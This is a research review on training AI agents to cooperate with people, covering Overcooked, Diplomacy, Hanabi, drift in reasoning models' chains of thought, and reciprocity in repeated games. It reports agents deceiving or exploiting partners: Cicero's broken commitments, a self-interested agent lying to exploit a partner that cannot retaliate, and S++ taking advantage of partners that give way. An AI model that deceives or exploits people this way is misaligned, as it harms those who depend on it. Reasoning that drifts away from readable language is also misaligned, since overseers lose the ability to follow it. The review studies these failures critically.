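GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent spends much of its practice with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add a second program, the adversary, which looks for partners that the agent handles badly. The difficulty is to define "badly". If the adversary simply looks for low scores, it will choose partners that no one could work with. Their method, GOAT, therefore has it maximise regret:

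regret = J(B, B) − J(B, A)

This is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. Suppose the generator can produce three partners:

| Partner | With its own copy | With the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cook | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Cook with an unfamiliar routine | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Cook who stands in a corner | 0 | 10 | −10 |

An adversary that minimises the score would choose the cook who stands in the corner, from whom the agent can learn little about cooperation. An adversary that maximises regret would choose the cook with the unfamiliar routine, because two partners who understood each other would score much higher. In the experiments, the score-minimising adversary did settle on partners that stood still in a corner, and the resulting agent scored lower with a human model.

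Earlier methods tried to produce varied partners by training them to do well with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else. Some of those partners learned a handshake, a sequence of moves that identified a copy, and sabotaged the game when the other player didn't return it. They resembled a discriminating policy, except that they refused to cooperate with unfamiliar AI agents as well as people. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by training their partner generator only on games between cooperating agents and then leaving it unchanged. The adversary can choose among the generated partners but can't alter the generator.

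In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, GAMMA, in Multi-Strategy Counter. (GAMMA's own gain was also 38%, by coincidence.) In plain Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA or of the collection of partners GAMMA had been trained on. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three were already close to the maximum score there.

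The 38% gain is less certain because the version of GAMMA in this comparison had learned only from simulated games, whereas the version adjusted with human games had done best in the earlier study. The reported p-values also look far too small. Each person played six games, one with each type of agent, and so few games seem unlikely to produce the value of 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ that the paper gives for one comparison. The test may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent. The gain may well be real, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

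### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Training with varied partners usually uses a single kitchen, and the skills an agent learns there can be narrow. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested a Fictitious Co-Play agent with unfamiliar AI partners in 100 new kitchens similar to the one it knew. It scored nothing in any of them. The researchers suggest that it had learned sequences of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left, rather than how to make soup.

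Their own method reverses the usual approach by having the agent practise only with copies of itself, but in a different, automatically generated kitchen each time. The generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. The method tests the suggestion by Carroll and colleagues that many kitchens would teach more general habits.

Training across many kitchens should favour habits that help almost everywhere, such as moving out of a partner's way, over conventions such as "I use the top pot", which is useless in a kitchen whose pots are side by side. This should happen even when an agent's only partners are copies of itself. Jha and colleagues first tested this in a small game in which two players have to reach different green squares. Agents trained on one arrangement failed with unfamiliar partners because each had fixed on a particular square. Agents trained on many arrangements scored 0.931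 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement they hadn't seen, where a player that always responded perfectly would score 0.955.

The researchers then had 80 people play Overcooked, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in the ring-shaped kitchen. The cross-environment agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in the kitchen used for the test (p < 0.001). It scored lower than an agent trained with E3T, another single-kitchen method. E3T makes the practice partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's moves.

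People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent the better partner. It collided with them less often than any other agent, and they found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that it lost points because it gave way and went along with people's inefficient plans, while E3T may have focused too much on the score. Further practice in a single kitchen raised the agent's score there with unfamiliar AI partners but made it perform worse in new kitchens.

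The result weakens the claim that self-play inevitably produces habits that other partners can't interpret. The problem may come largely from training in a single kitchen, where an arbitrary routine works every time. However, the generated kitchens all shared the same rules, tools and recipe, so the study doesn't show whether habits learned in them would help with other tasks.

### Does a high score mean that the partners cooperate?

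The score can be high when a person works around an agent's bad habits, when the person does most of the work, or when a skilled agent does most of it and ignores the person.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., AAAI 2026) proposes measuring cooperation separately. It describes every action by the conditions it requires and the effects it has. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effect of one supplies a condition that the other requires, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup rather than merely going back and forth between the cooks.

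The researchers recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four types of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility agents. (The other two, MEP and COLE, also practised with collections of simulated partners.) In one kitchen, neither cook could make a soup alone. In the other, Counter Circuit, cooperation was optional. They counted how often people did something that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter, and how often the agent ignored it:

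| Agent | Constructive handovers, cooperation optional | Offers ignored, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers, cooperation required | Offers ignored, cooperation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 1.89 | 70% | 11.37 | 38% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 1.38 | 81% | 12.05 | 41% |
| MEP | 0.92 | 82% | 8.69 | 40% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.97 | 98% | 7.06 | 37% |

Where cooperation was required, teams with more constructive handovers also scored higher (r = 0.81). Where it was optional, the correlation was only 0.19. The strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because no soup reaches a customer in that kitchen without a handover. The weak one is more informative, because it shows that when one cook can manage alone, the score is a poor measure of whether two cooks helped each other.

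But few handovers don't necessarily mean poor cooperation. Two people who each make their own soups and stay out of each other's way may be dividing the work sensibly, but the measure doesn't count this as cooperation. It also counts any onion on the counter as an offer, even if the person only put it down to free their hands. A test with a scripted partner avoids the second problem because, throughout the game, the script put onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE still ignored 89% of these offers, and the Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility agents ignored all of them.

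This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that their agent passed onions across the counter with people more often than other agents did. Both findings can be true, since an agent can use the counter better than other agents do and still miss most of its chances to use it. Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive handovers during training. Handovers increased while scores stayed about the same, but these preliminary results come from training, not from games with people.

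### What people like in a partner

People often prefer the agents they score best with, as they did with Fictitious Co-Play. When scores and preferences differ, the reason tends to be how the agent behaves during the task. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people clearly preferred the agent trained on a human model to the one from a jointly trained population (p = 0.003), although they delivered about as many soups with each. Participants in the study by Liang and colleagues liked agents that adapted to them and acted consistently. One was pleased that the agent had copied their trick of leaving onions on the counter to save time, while others complained of partners that moved onions around for no apparent reason. GOAT greatly improved scores in the harder kitchen, but people found it about as frustrating as the other agents.

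People may also want a say in what their partner does. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) trained an Overcooked agent whose rewards for adding onions, filling dishes and delivering soup changed from game to game. The agent could see the current settings, so it learned a different way of playing for each combination. During a game, a person could encourage or discourage each of the three activities. Participants found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they had these controls. In a separate experiment, 59 people compared it with a self-play agent while the controls were hidden and set to neutral. The controllable agent was still the better partner. Practising many styles of play with itself apparently gave it some of the benefits of training with varied partners.

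If people can control an agent, it also has less need to guess what they want. An agent that has never worked with someone who prefers tomatoes can still help such a person if they can tell it to leave the onions alone. But the agent must have practised with the relevant setting, and its designers have to think of that setting in advance.

These studies are weaker evidence about trust because their games mostly lasted about a minute. People can get annoyed with a partner in that time, but they can hardly learn when to rely on it. Biswas and colleagues cite research suggesting that trust suffers when one partner's attempts to cooperate go unanswered. If so, the ignored onions might matter more over a month of working together than in a single game.

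### People outside the range

Training an agent to do well on average across a set of partners prepares it for people only if their behavior falls within the range of those partners' behavior, or close enough that the same responses work. Adding more partners that cook onion soup, however varied their conventions and skill, would not have prepared the Fictitious Co-Play agent for a person who wanted tomato soup.

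It is hard to know in advance whether the range of training partners is wide enough. Researchers often check by testing the agent with a model of human behavior, but Yu and colleagues found that such models reproduced only a small part of what people did in the recorded games. An agent can pass this check and still fail with people whose behavior the model doesn't capture. Tests with real people are better, but the participants in these studies were mostly students, young volunteers or workers recruited online, and they all played a simple game according to instructions.

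Some gaps would remain even with far more partners. A frozen partner follows the same policy in every game, while a person learns, gets bored, changes plans and forms a view of the agent. The proof by Yu and colleagues covers only people who don't adapt. The partners also can't talk, so the agent never learns to ask what someone wants. Finally, an agent in Overcooked can't see whether a person or a program controls the other cook, so an agent that succeeds in the game might still treat people and programs differently in a setting where it knows who is human.

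Cross-environment training instead assumes that habits which work in many places will also suit people, whether or not the agent has practised with anyone like them. This seems to be right for avoiding collisions in a kitchen. It is less likely to hold where people follow an arbitrary custom of their own, such as the meaning experienced Hanabi players give to a hint, because an agent could not learn that custom however many new kitchens it practised in.

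The range of possible partners also grows quickly as tasks become more complex. Strouse and colleagues used a game with six possible actions and one kind of soup, and they warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large collection of partners. In a shared codebase, people can differ in what they regard as finished, how they name things, which files they want left alone and how much they want to be told. A developer who generates partners for such a task has to decide which of these differences to include, and the agent will first encounter the rest when it works with a real person.

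## Keeping agents close to human play and human language

Training with varied partners widens the range of behaviour an agent can handle. A second group of methods keeps the agent's own behaviour close to that of humans. Developers first train a human model on recordings of people, then reward the agent for good results and penalise it for acting in ways that people rarely do. The idea is that people will find it easier to work with an agent that behaves like other people.

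### Reward minus a charge for unusual behaviour

Let A be the agent's policy and M the human model. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ × D(A ‖ M)

where λ is a number the developers choose and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(A ‖ M) = Σₐ A(a) × ln( A(a) / M(a) )

A(a) and M(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the human model choose action a. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio A(a)/M(a) for each action, then averages these values, weighting each by how often the agent chooses that action. The divergence is zero if the two act identically. It is large if the agent often does something people hardly ever do, but small if the agent only avoids something people do occasionally.

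In the earlier example, agents claim sections of a report with blank lines or with messages. When an agent works with copies of itself, blank lines earn 10 points and messages earn 9. Suppose people use messages 95% of the time and blank lines 5%.

| Way of acting | Reward | Divergence | Score if λ = 0.2 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 9.05 | 0 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| Always messages | 9 | 0.05 | 8.99 | 8.90 |
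| Always blank lines | 10 | 3.00 | 9.40 | 4.01 |

With a low λ, blank lines are worth the charge, but with a high λ they are not. The best policy of all is a mixture:

A(a) ∝ M(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the reward expected from action a. In this example, the agent uses blank lines 89% of the time if λ is 0.2 and 8% of the time if λ is 2.

Training still never computes J(A, H), the agent's score with a real person. It relies on the assumption that people will cooperate well with an agent that acts roughly as they do.

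### Diplomacy without human data

The board game Diplomacy has provided much of the evidence for this approach. Seven players, each commanding a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. They submit their orders at the same time, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without allies. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, describe players as gaining resources "through a mix of teamwork and betrayal". In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from moves.

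Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without any human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria against top human players and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. That version is purely competitive, so an agent doesn't need to share its opponent's conventions.

The full game went very differently. The researchers squared each player's number of supply centres and divided the result by the sum of the squares for all players, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, averaged 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORA agents averaged 1.1%. Each did badly among copies of the other, which suggests that they had learned incompatible ways of playing. Two DORA agents from separate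 training runs had the same problem, averaging 7.5% and 3.2% when each played among copies of the other.

A likely reason is that the agents had different conventions for who attacks and who supports. These tests used only AI players, so they did not show how well DORA would play with people.

### Diplodocus and its human opponents

A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent that also learned through self-play but was penalized for departing from human play. On each turn, it predicts what the other players might do under a range of values of λ, the weight of this penalty. At the low end, players pursue almost nothing but reward, and at the high end, they stay fairly close to human habits. Diplodocus then usually chooses its own move with a very low λ,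 so the model of human play affects its predictions about others more than its own moves.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share. A fourth agent, BRBot, averaged 23%. It had trained with players that imitated people, but had no penalty for departing from human play in its own moves. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so human data clearly seems to help, but the additional benefit of the penalty is uncertain. The researchers say the results don't conclusively show a difference between Diplodocus and either BRBot or the best humans.

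Their training experiments give a better reason to keep the penalty for departing from human play. One agent began self-play with a policy learned from human games but trained without the penalty. It became worse at predicting human moves as training continued, whereas a version of Diplodocus trained with the penalty kept most of its accuracy while its score rose. Language models also start from human data and could lose accuracy in the same way.

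### Cicero's victories and its promises

Diplodocus shows that an agent can win in games with people, but winning doesn't make it a good ally, because a player can do well by exploiting cooperative partners. Still, when three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which, each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The game didn't allow talking, so nobody could make an explicit promise, and the tournament provides little evidence about honesty.

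Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players talk, and it negotiates in ordinary English. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) report that it scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. They ran 24 games of their own, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Because it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win.

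To test whether Cicero's messages helped it win, the researchers had it play 180 games against copies of itself, in which three of the seven players could send messages. In some games these players wrote freely, in others only messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the messages were random ones from old games. The best condition gained players 0.2 supply centres over random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 centres. Cicero apparently owed most of its success to tactics.

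In the games with people, the researchers looked for broken commitments, where a player promised a move and then ordered something else. Both humans and Cicero broke commitments, but Cicero did so less often:

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

This is only modest evidence of honesty. About half of the cases the automatic detector flagged were false alarms, and it missed betrayals that involved no specific move, such as agreeing to an alliance and then abandoning it. A broken commitment is also not necessarily a lie, because a player may change plans and neglect to tell an ally, though the ally is still misled. Cicero writes its messages to fit the moves it is planning at the time, which may explain its low rate better than any influence from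 human play.

People nonetheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. Their suspicions were not very reliable, since they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages between humans. They also knew they were playing with a bot and became fairly good at recognising it, so they may have distrusted it partly because it was a machine.

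People also lied to Cicero more than to one another. The researchers report 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to other people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that people sent. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent one another. Lies made up about 5.3% of the messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to other people, so the difference remains but is smaller than in the raw counts.

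Cicero was also a less persuasive ally than humans were. Its attempts to change people's plans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for attempts by other people. An agent that keeps its promises fairly well can still contribute little to an alliance if its partners don't trust its suggestions.

### Hanabi with many human games, and with few

In Hanabi, all players share one score, so rivalry can't explain a failure to cooperate. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used about 240,000 human games to train an agent called piKL3. They built models of human players at different skill levels, then trained the agent to play well with those models while penalising it for unusual moves. Without the penalty, the agent might learn strange moves that would confuse a person but happen to make a model respond well, because the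 model never saw such moves in the recorded games.

Fifty-six people of varying skill played one game each with a human expert, with piKL3 and with an agent that had practised with a human model but without a penalty for departing from human play. They averaged 14.54 points with the expert, 17.18 with piKL3 and 16.73 with the other agent, so both agents were better partners for strangers than experienced humans were. But the 14 testers who called themselves experts averaged 23.14 with a human expert and 19.29 with piKL3. These testers and the human expert probably shared conventions that were less common in the agent's training data, most of which came from weaker players on another website.

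In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the agent that had no penalty for departing from human play, a difference again too small to be conclusive (p = 0.097). As in Diplomacy, the evidence for using human data is stronger than the evidence for the penalty.

Developers rarely have 240,000 recordings of the task they care about. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* therefore gives participants only 1,858 two-player games, then tests their agents with human models built from more than 100,000. The initial results for two players were

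| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 |
| Practice with a human model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a charge for unusual moves | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning trains a series of increasingly sophisticated agents without human data. Adding a penalty for departing from a model of human play did little better than ordinary self-play, probably because the human model was so poor, averaging only 2.12 points. With the full collection of recordings, the same general method worked well enough for the organisers to use it to build their test partners. Imitation alone had produced two-player models that scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. Further training with the penalty cut this to 0.1%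 or less, and the models remained almost as good at predicting human moves.

The results also show that playing like a person and playing well with one are different skills. The organisers measured how well each agent predicted the moves in unseen human games, with a lower score meaning better predictions. The agent trained with the penalty scored 0.96, while the one that practised with a human model scored 10.82. Yet the second agent was by far the better partner. It had learned how to respond to a partner that acts like a person.

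These partners are only models of people from one online community, and the organisers have not yet tested them in games with real humans.

### Language drift

Agents that write to each other face the same problem with words. If two agents earn a reward whenever one understands the other, they could swap the meanings of "left" and "right" and earn just as much, because the reward doesn't favour ordinary English over a private code. Researchers use the term "language drift" for a gradual move away from ordinary language.

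Sullivan and Koller (2026) describe two early examples in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel found that agents starting from scratch invented a language of abstract symbols when this helped them reach their goals. Two years later, Lazaridou and colleagues trained small language models on games in which one agent has to tell another which object it means. These models started with human words, but some words changed meaning during training.

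The newer evidence comes mostly from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought for their own use before answering a difficult question. Developers often train these models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a model isn't penalized if people can't follow its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained largely this way, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. They also reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions". Another study they cite found that removing illegible passages made models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the passages were useful to the models even though people couldn't understand them.

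To study the cause, Sullivan and Koller trained copies of three small models on school maths problems, some by rewarding correct answers and others by having them imitate written solutions. They then cut each chain of thought at different points and asked other language models to guess the final answer from what remained. The easier the answer was to guess, the more legible they considered the reasoning.

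Sullivan and Koller found that two of the models, Llama and Gemma, reasoned less legibly after training with rewards than after imitation, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For the third, Qwen, there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen already produced the right answer somewhere in its output 61% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so it mostly had to learn when to stop writing. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new.

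They also had models from separate runs read one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained with rewards understood each other less well than those trained by imitation. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction, much as separate self-play runs arrive at different conventions.

The explanation is plausible, but tests on three small models and one set of problems aren't enough to establish it. Qwen might differ from the other two for reasons unrelated to how much it had to learn. The readers were language models rather than people, and none of the models had a teammate, so applying the result to messages between agents is an inference. The agents that Jha and colleagues trained in teams kept writing messages a person could follow, although their tasks were easy and left little to invent.

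If drift does reach those messages, a charge for departing from ordinary language could limit it. Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore cost performance. Their proof is less worrying than it sounds. They define drift as

drift = D(P ‖ A), averaged over prompts

where P is the distribution of what people would write, including their answers. Suppose that people give a certain wrong answer 1% of the time and the model gives it with probability ε. This adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/ε) to the sum, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A model could therefore drift infinitely far just by never making a human mistake, with every word of its reasoning in plain English. The authors acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that correct answers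 after mistaken human reasoning would mean that the reasoning had changed its meaning.

DeepSeek's developers found that encouraging their model to keep to one language made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. It remains unclear how much performance would drop if developers tried to prevent more serious drift from human language, or to keep messages understandable to a teammate.

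Drift can also affect text meant for people. Users have built tools that translate the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plainer English. Sullivan and Koller give an example in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." They don't show that training with rewards caused this style, but a person who joins a team of agents would have to read a lot of it.

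### Human habits include rivalry and deceit

Staying close to human behaviour makes an agent easier to predict, but it doesn't make the agent kinder or more honest. People marked 318 of their own messages as lies in the Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised. A model trained on such games would learn to lie as well as to negotiate.

The formula for the best policy shows how far the charge can help. Suppose that people in a certain position betray an ally 20% of the time, and that betrayal is worth 2 points more than loyalty. The agent's odds of betraying are then

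0.25 × exp( 2 / λ )

With λ = 2, the agent betrays 40% of the time, and with λ = 20, about 22%. Raising λ further brings the rate closer to 20% but never below it. As long as betrayal increases the agent's reward, the penalty can make the agent no more loyal than the people it learned from. To make it more loyal than that, developers would have to change the reward or remove betrayals from the recordings.

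An agent may also learn the habits of one online community from these recordings, or people's tendency to favour their own group. Most of the recordings involve only humans, so they don't show how someone should act as one of twenty AI agents with a single human colleague. The human model can only extrapolate what staying close to human behaviour would mean in that situation.

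## Reciprocity between AI agents and people when their interests differ

The games Overcooked and Hanabi give both partners the same reward. When interests differ, reciprocity often keeps people cooperating, with each side helping because the other will respond in kind. Agents can learn to reciprocate from AI partners that notice cheating and retaliate. Whether they also reciprocate with people depends partly on whether people can notice cheating and retaliate too.

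### How the threat of retaliation supports cooperation

The standard model of reciprocity is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player's possible payoffs have customary letters:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

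Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection, then defects forever. A player who always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects from the start gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

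δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Permanent retaliation is the harshest response this game allows, so no threat can sustain steady cooperation when δ is below 0.5. Milder responses require a higher δ. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, requires δ to be at least 2/3, because otherwise a player does better by alternating between defecting and cooperating. A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if both players always defect, neither has a reason to change, however long the game lasts.

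Now take the agent from the earlier ten-round example, which chooses whichever earns more, steady cooperation or steady defection. At δ = 0.9, the game again lasts ten rounds on average:

| Partner | δ | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that retaliates | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | cooperates |
| Person who retaliates | 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | defects |
| Person who never notices | 0.9 | 30 | 50 | defects |

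The agent applies the same rule to people and AI agents. It would cheat a person or an AI agent that it expected to meet only once, and it would cooperate with an observant human colleague on a long project. But someone who watched it work with AI agents on long projects and with people on single requests would probably conclude that it favors AI agents over people.

In the last row, no value of δ is high enough, because defecting gains the agent 2 points in every round. The same is true if the person notices but can't respond.

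Most people fall somewhere in between. If a person notices each defection with probability q, and retaliates permanently once they do, cooperation pays when

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ × (T − R)/(R − P)

With these payoffs the second fraction is 1. At δ = 0.9, the person needs to notice only one defection in nine, but at δ = 0.6 they need to notice two in three. Weaker retaliation also raises the threshold for δ, from 0.5 to 2/3 if the person can only push the agent down to 2 points a round instead of 1. If they can't push the agent below 3, the threat of retaliation can't deter defection.

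### Partners who cannot repay

These conditions suggest a pessimistic argument. Training in mixed-motive games rewards an agent for cooperating only where the partner's response makes cooperation worthwhile, so what the agent learns depends on the partner's ability to respond. As AI systems become more capable, people will find it harder to notice when an agent has cheated them, to do anything about it, or to offer anything the agent needs. Cooperation learned as reciprocity would then fail when people most depend on it.

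The second step is questionable. If every partner in training can retaliate, training can't distinguish between "cooperate" and "cooperate with partners who can retaliate", just as it can't distinguish between inclusive and discriminating policies when every partner is an AI. Adding partners who can't retaliate protects helpless people only if the reward also counts what happens to those partners. If the reward consists only of the agent's own points, the agent will learn that cheating these partners earns 5 points a round instead of 3.

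One reply to the argument is that courts can retaliate on the victim's behalf. In a single encounter with a cooperative person, an agent gains 2 points by cheating, so an expected penalty of more than 2 points removes the incentive. If courts catch one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 points. However, the company pays the fine, so the agent's behaviour changes only if the company changes the reward or retrains the model in response.

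Reputation could also replace the victim's own response. Suppose an agent is almost certain to have further partners (δ = 0.99), and all of them stop cooperating once a defection is discovered. By the formula above, the agent does better by cooperating even if only about one defection in 99 is discovered. A deployed model has conversations with millions of people, but the calculation applies only if the model treats all those conversations as one long game. If developers reward it for the outcome of each conversation separately, the game ends when the conversation does. An agent that can predict which defections will be discovered also has a reason to avoid only those.

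AI agents might acquire a disposition to cooperate that doesn't depend on being repaid. Many people seem to have one. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger et al., 2021), 49% of people who played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous human stranger cooperated, though the stranger could neither reward nor punish them afterwards. Language models may pick up a similar disposition from human text and from their training as assistants, but it may not survive training that rewards something else.

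### Crandall's algorithm with copies and with people

The clearest direct comparison between copies and people in these games comes from an algorithm called S++. It doesn't train with copies in advance. Given a game's payoffs, it computes a set of strategies, called experts, and switches between them as it plays. Some experts offer the partner a particular bargain and punish deviations from it, while others go along with what the partner seems to want. S++ keeps an aspiration level α, which is the payoff per round it treats as achievable, and considers only experts that could reach it. After following one expert for m rounds, it updates the level:

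α ← λᵐ α + (1 − λᵐ) × (average payoff in those rounds)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Disappointing results lower the aspiration level, which brings more modest bargains into consideration.

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) tested S++ with 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The participants played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above divided by five. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and the participants knew neither its length nor whether their partner was human. Pairs of S++ earned more than pairs of people in every game except Chicken, in which each player gains by standing firm but both lose badly if neither yields. With a human partner, S++ earned about as much as a person did. The researchers took this as a sign that machines were catching up with humans at cooperation.

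Four years later, *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reached a less optimistic conclusion from a study of the same design. S++ had outperformed 24 other algorithms in games between machines, and it learned to cooperate with a copy of itself. But when it played with a person, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. The two papers are compatible because people also often failed to cooperate with each other. A person and S++ cooperated about as often as two people did, but less often than two copies of S++.

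The researchers suspected that the problem was a lack of communication. They built a version, S#, that could exchange messages with its partner before each round, using a fixed list of phrases for proposals, threats, praise and so on. S# derives its messages from the plan of the expert it is following, so it usually does what it announces. It also uses its partner's proposals to narrow its choice of expert.

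In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. Being able to send messages doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, for pairs of people and for people paired with S#. This suggests that the earlier failure was partly a failure to coordinate, even though the players' interests differed. A short message can clarify whether a move is a one-off punishment or a refusal to cooperate, or whether it is an offer to take turns or a mistake. Players can't easily tell these apart from the moves alone.

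Pairs of S# still did better than any pair that included a human. Crandall and colleagues traced this to two human habits. Many participants stopped cooperating after cooperation was well established, which nearly always left them worse off, and a sizable portion broke some of their promises. The researchers estimated that pairs of people who avoided both habits would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#.

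An important limit of this success is that the computer interface hid who the partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Karpus and colleagues cite a later experiment in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing with a machine.

When its partner was weak, S++ also behaved much as the pessimistic argument predicts. In Chicken, it began by demanding the larger payoff from a copy of itself and settled for a fair outcome only when the copy wouldn't give in. Against a simpler learning program that did give in, it kept taking the larger payoff. Its designers count taking advantage of a partner that yields as a strength, and it is one for a program whose only purpose is to earn points.

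### Language models rewarded for their own points

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models would keep cooperating when trained on games like these. They trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, rewarding each player for its own points. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed its name and labelled the moves A and B so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about it.

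The more elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, both players privately receive a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1, but neither knows who won until they compare hands. Each sends one message, then both propose how many of the ten coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands truthfully and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

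In every game, ordinary training led to greedy play. All the models started the prisoner's dilemma with better results than constant defection would give, then drifted towards defection during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents still told each other clearly and honestly what hands they had, but they stopped cooperating and proposed to take every coin.

The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out for the agent than usual. The new method adds a second term:

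credit = A + c × B × G

Here A is the agent's own advantage from the action, B is the partner's advantage, G is the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier in the game, and c is a positive weight. Suppose c = 1 and a generous move has A = −1 and B = 2. If the game has gone well for the agent so far (G = 1), the credit is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes generosity more likely. If it has gone badly (G = −1), the credit is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes generosity less likely. Training therefore pushes the agent to return both good and bad treatment.

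In the prisoner's dilemma, this method produced tit-for-tat agents, which cooperated with copies of themselves and lost little to a program that always defected. In Trust-and-Split, agents in six of eight training runs learned to give the coins to whoever valued them more. Rewarding agents for the two players' combined points also produced full cooperation between copies, but greedy agents easily exploited the agents trained this way.

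A further test checks almost directly the argument about partners who can't retaliate. It used ordinary, self-interested training and changed only the partner. Against a frozen copy of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the agent did badly at first. After about 150 training steps it began to exploit its partner, sometimes by lying about which hand had won, and the gap between their rewards widened. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, which would have retaliated, the same kind of training produced cooperation. Whether the agent learned to cooperate or to deceive seems to have depended on the partner's ability to respond, although the first result comes from a single run and the second used the six most cooperative agents.

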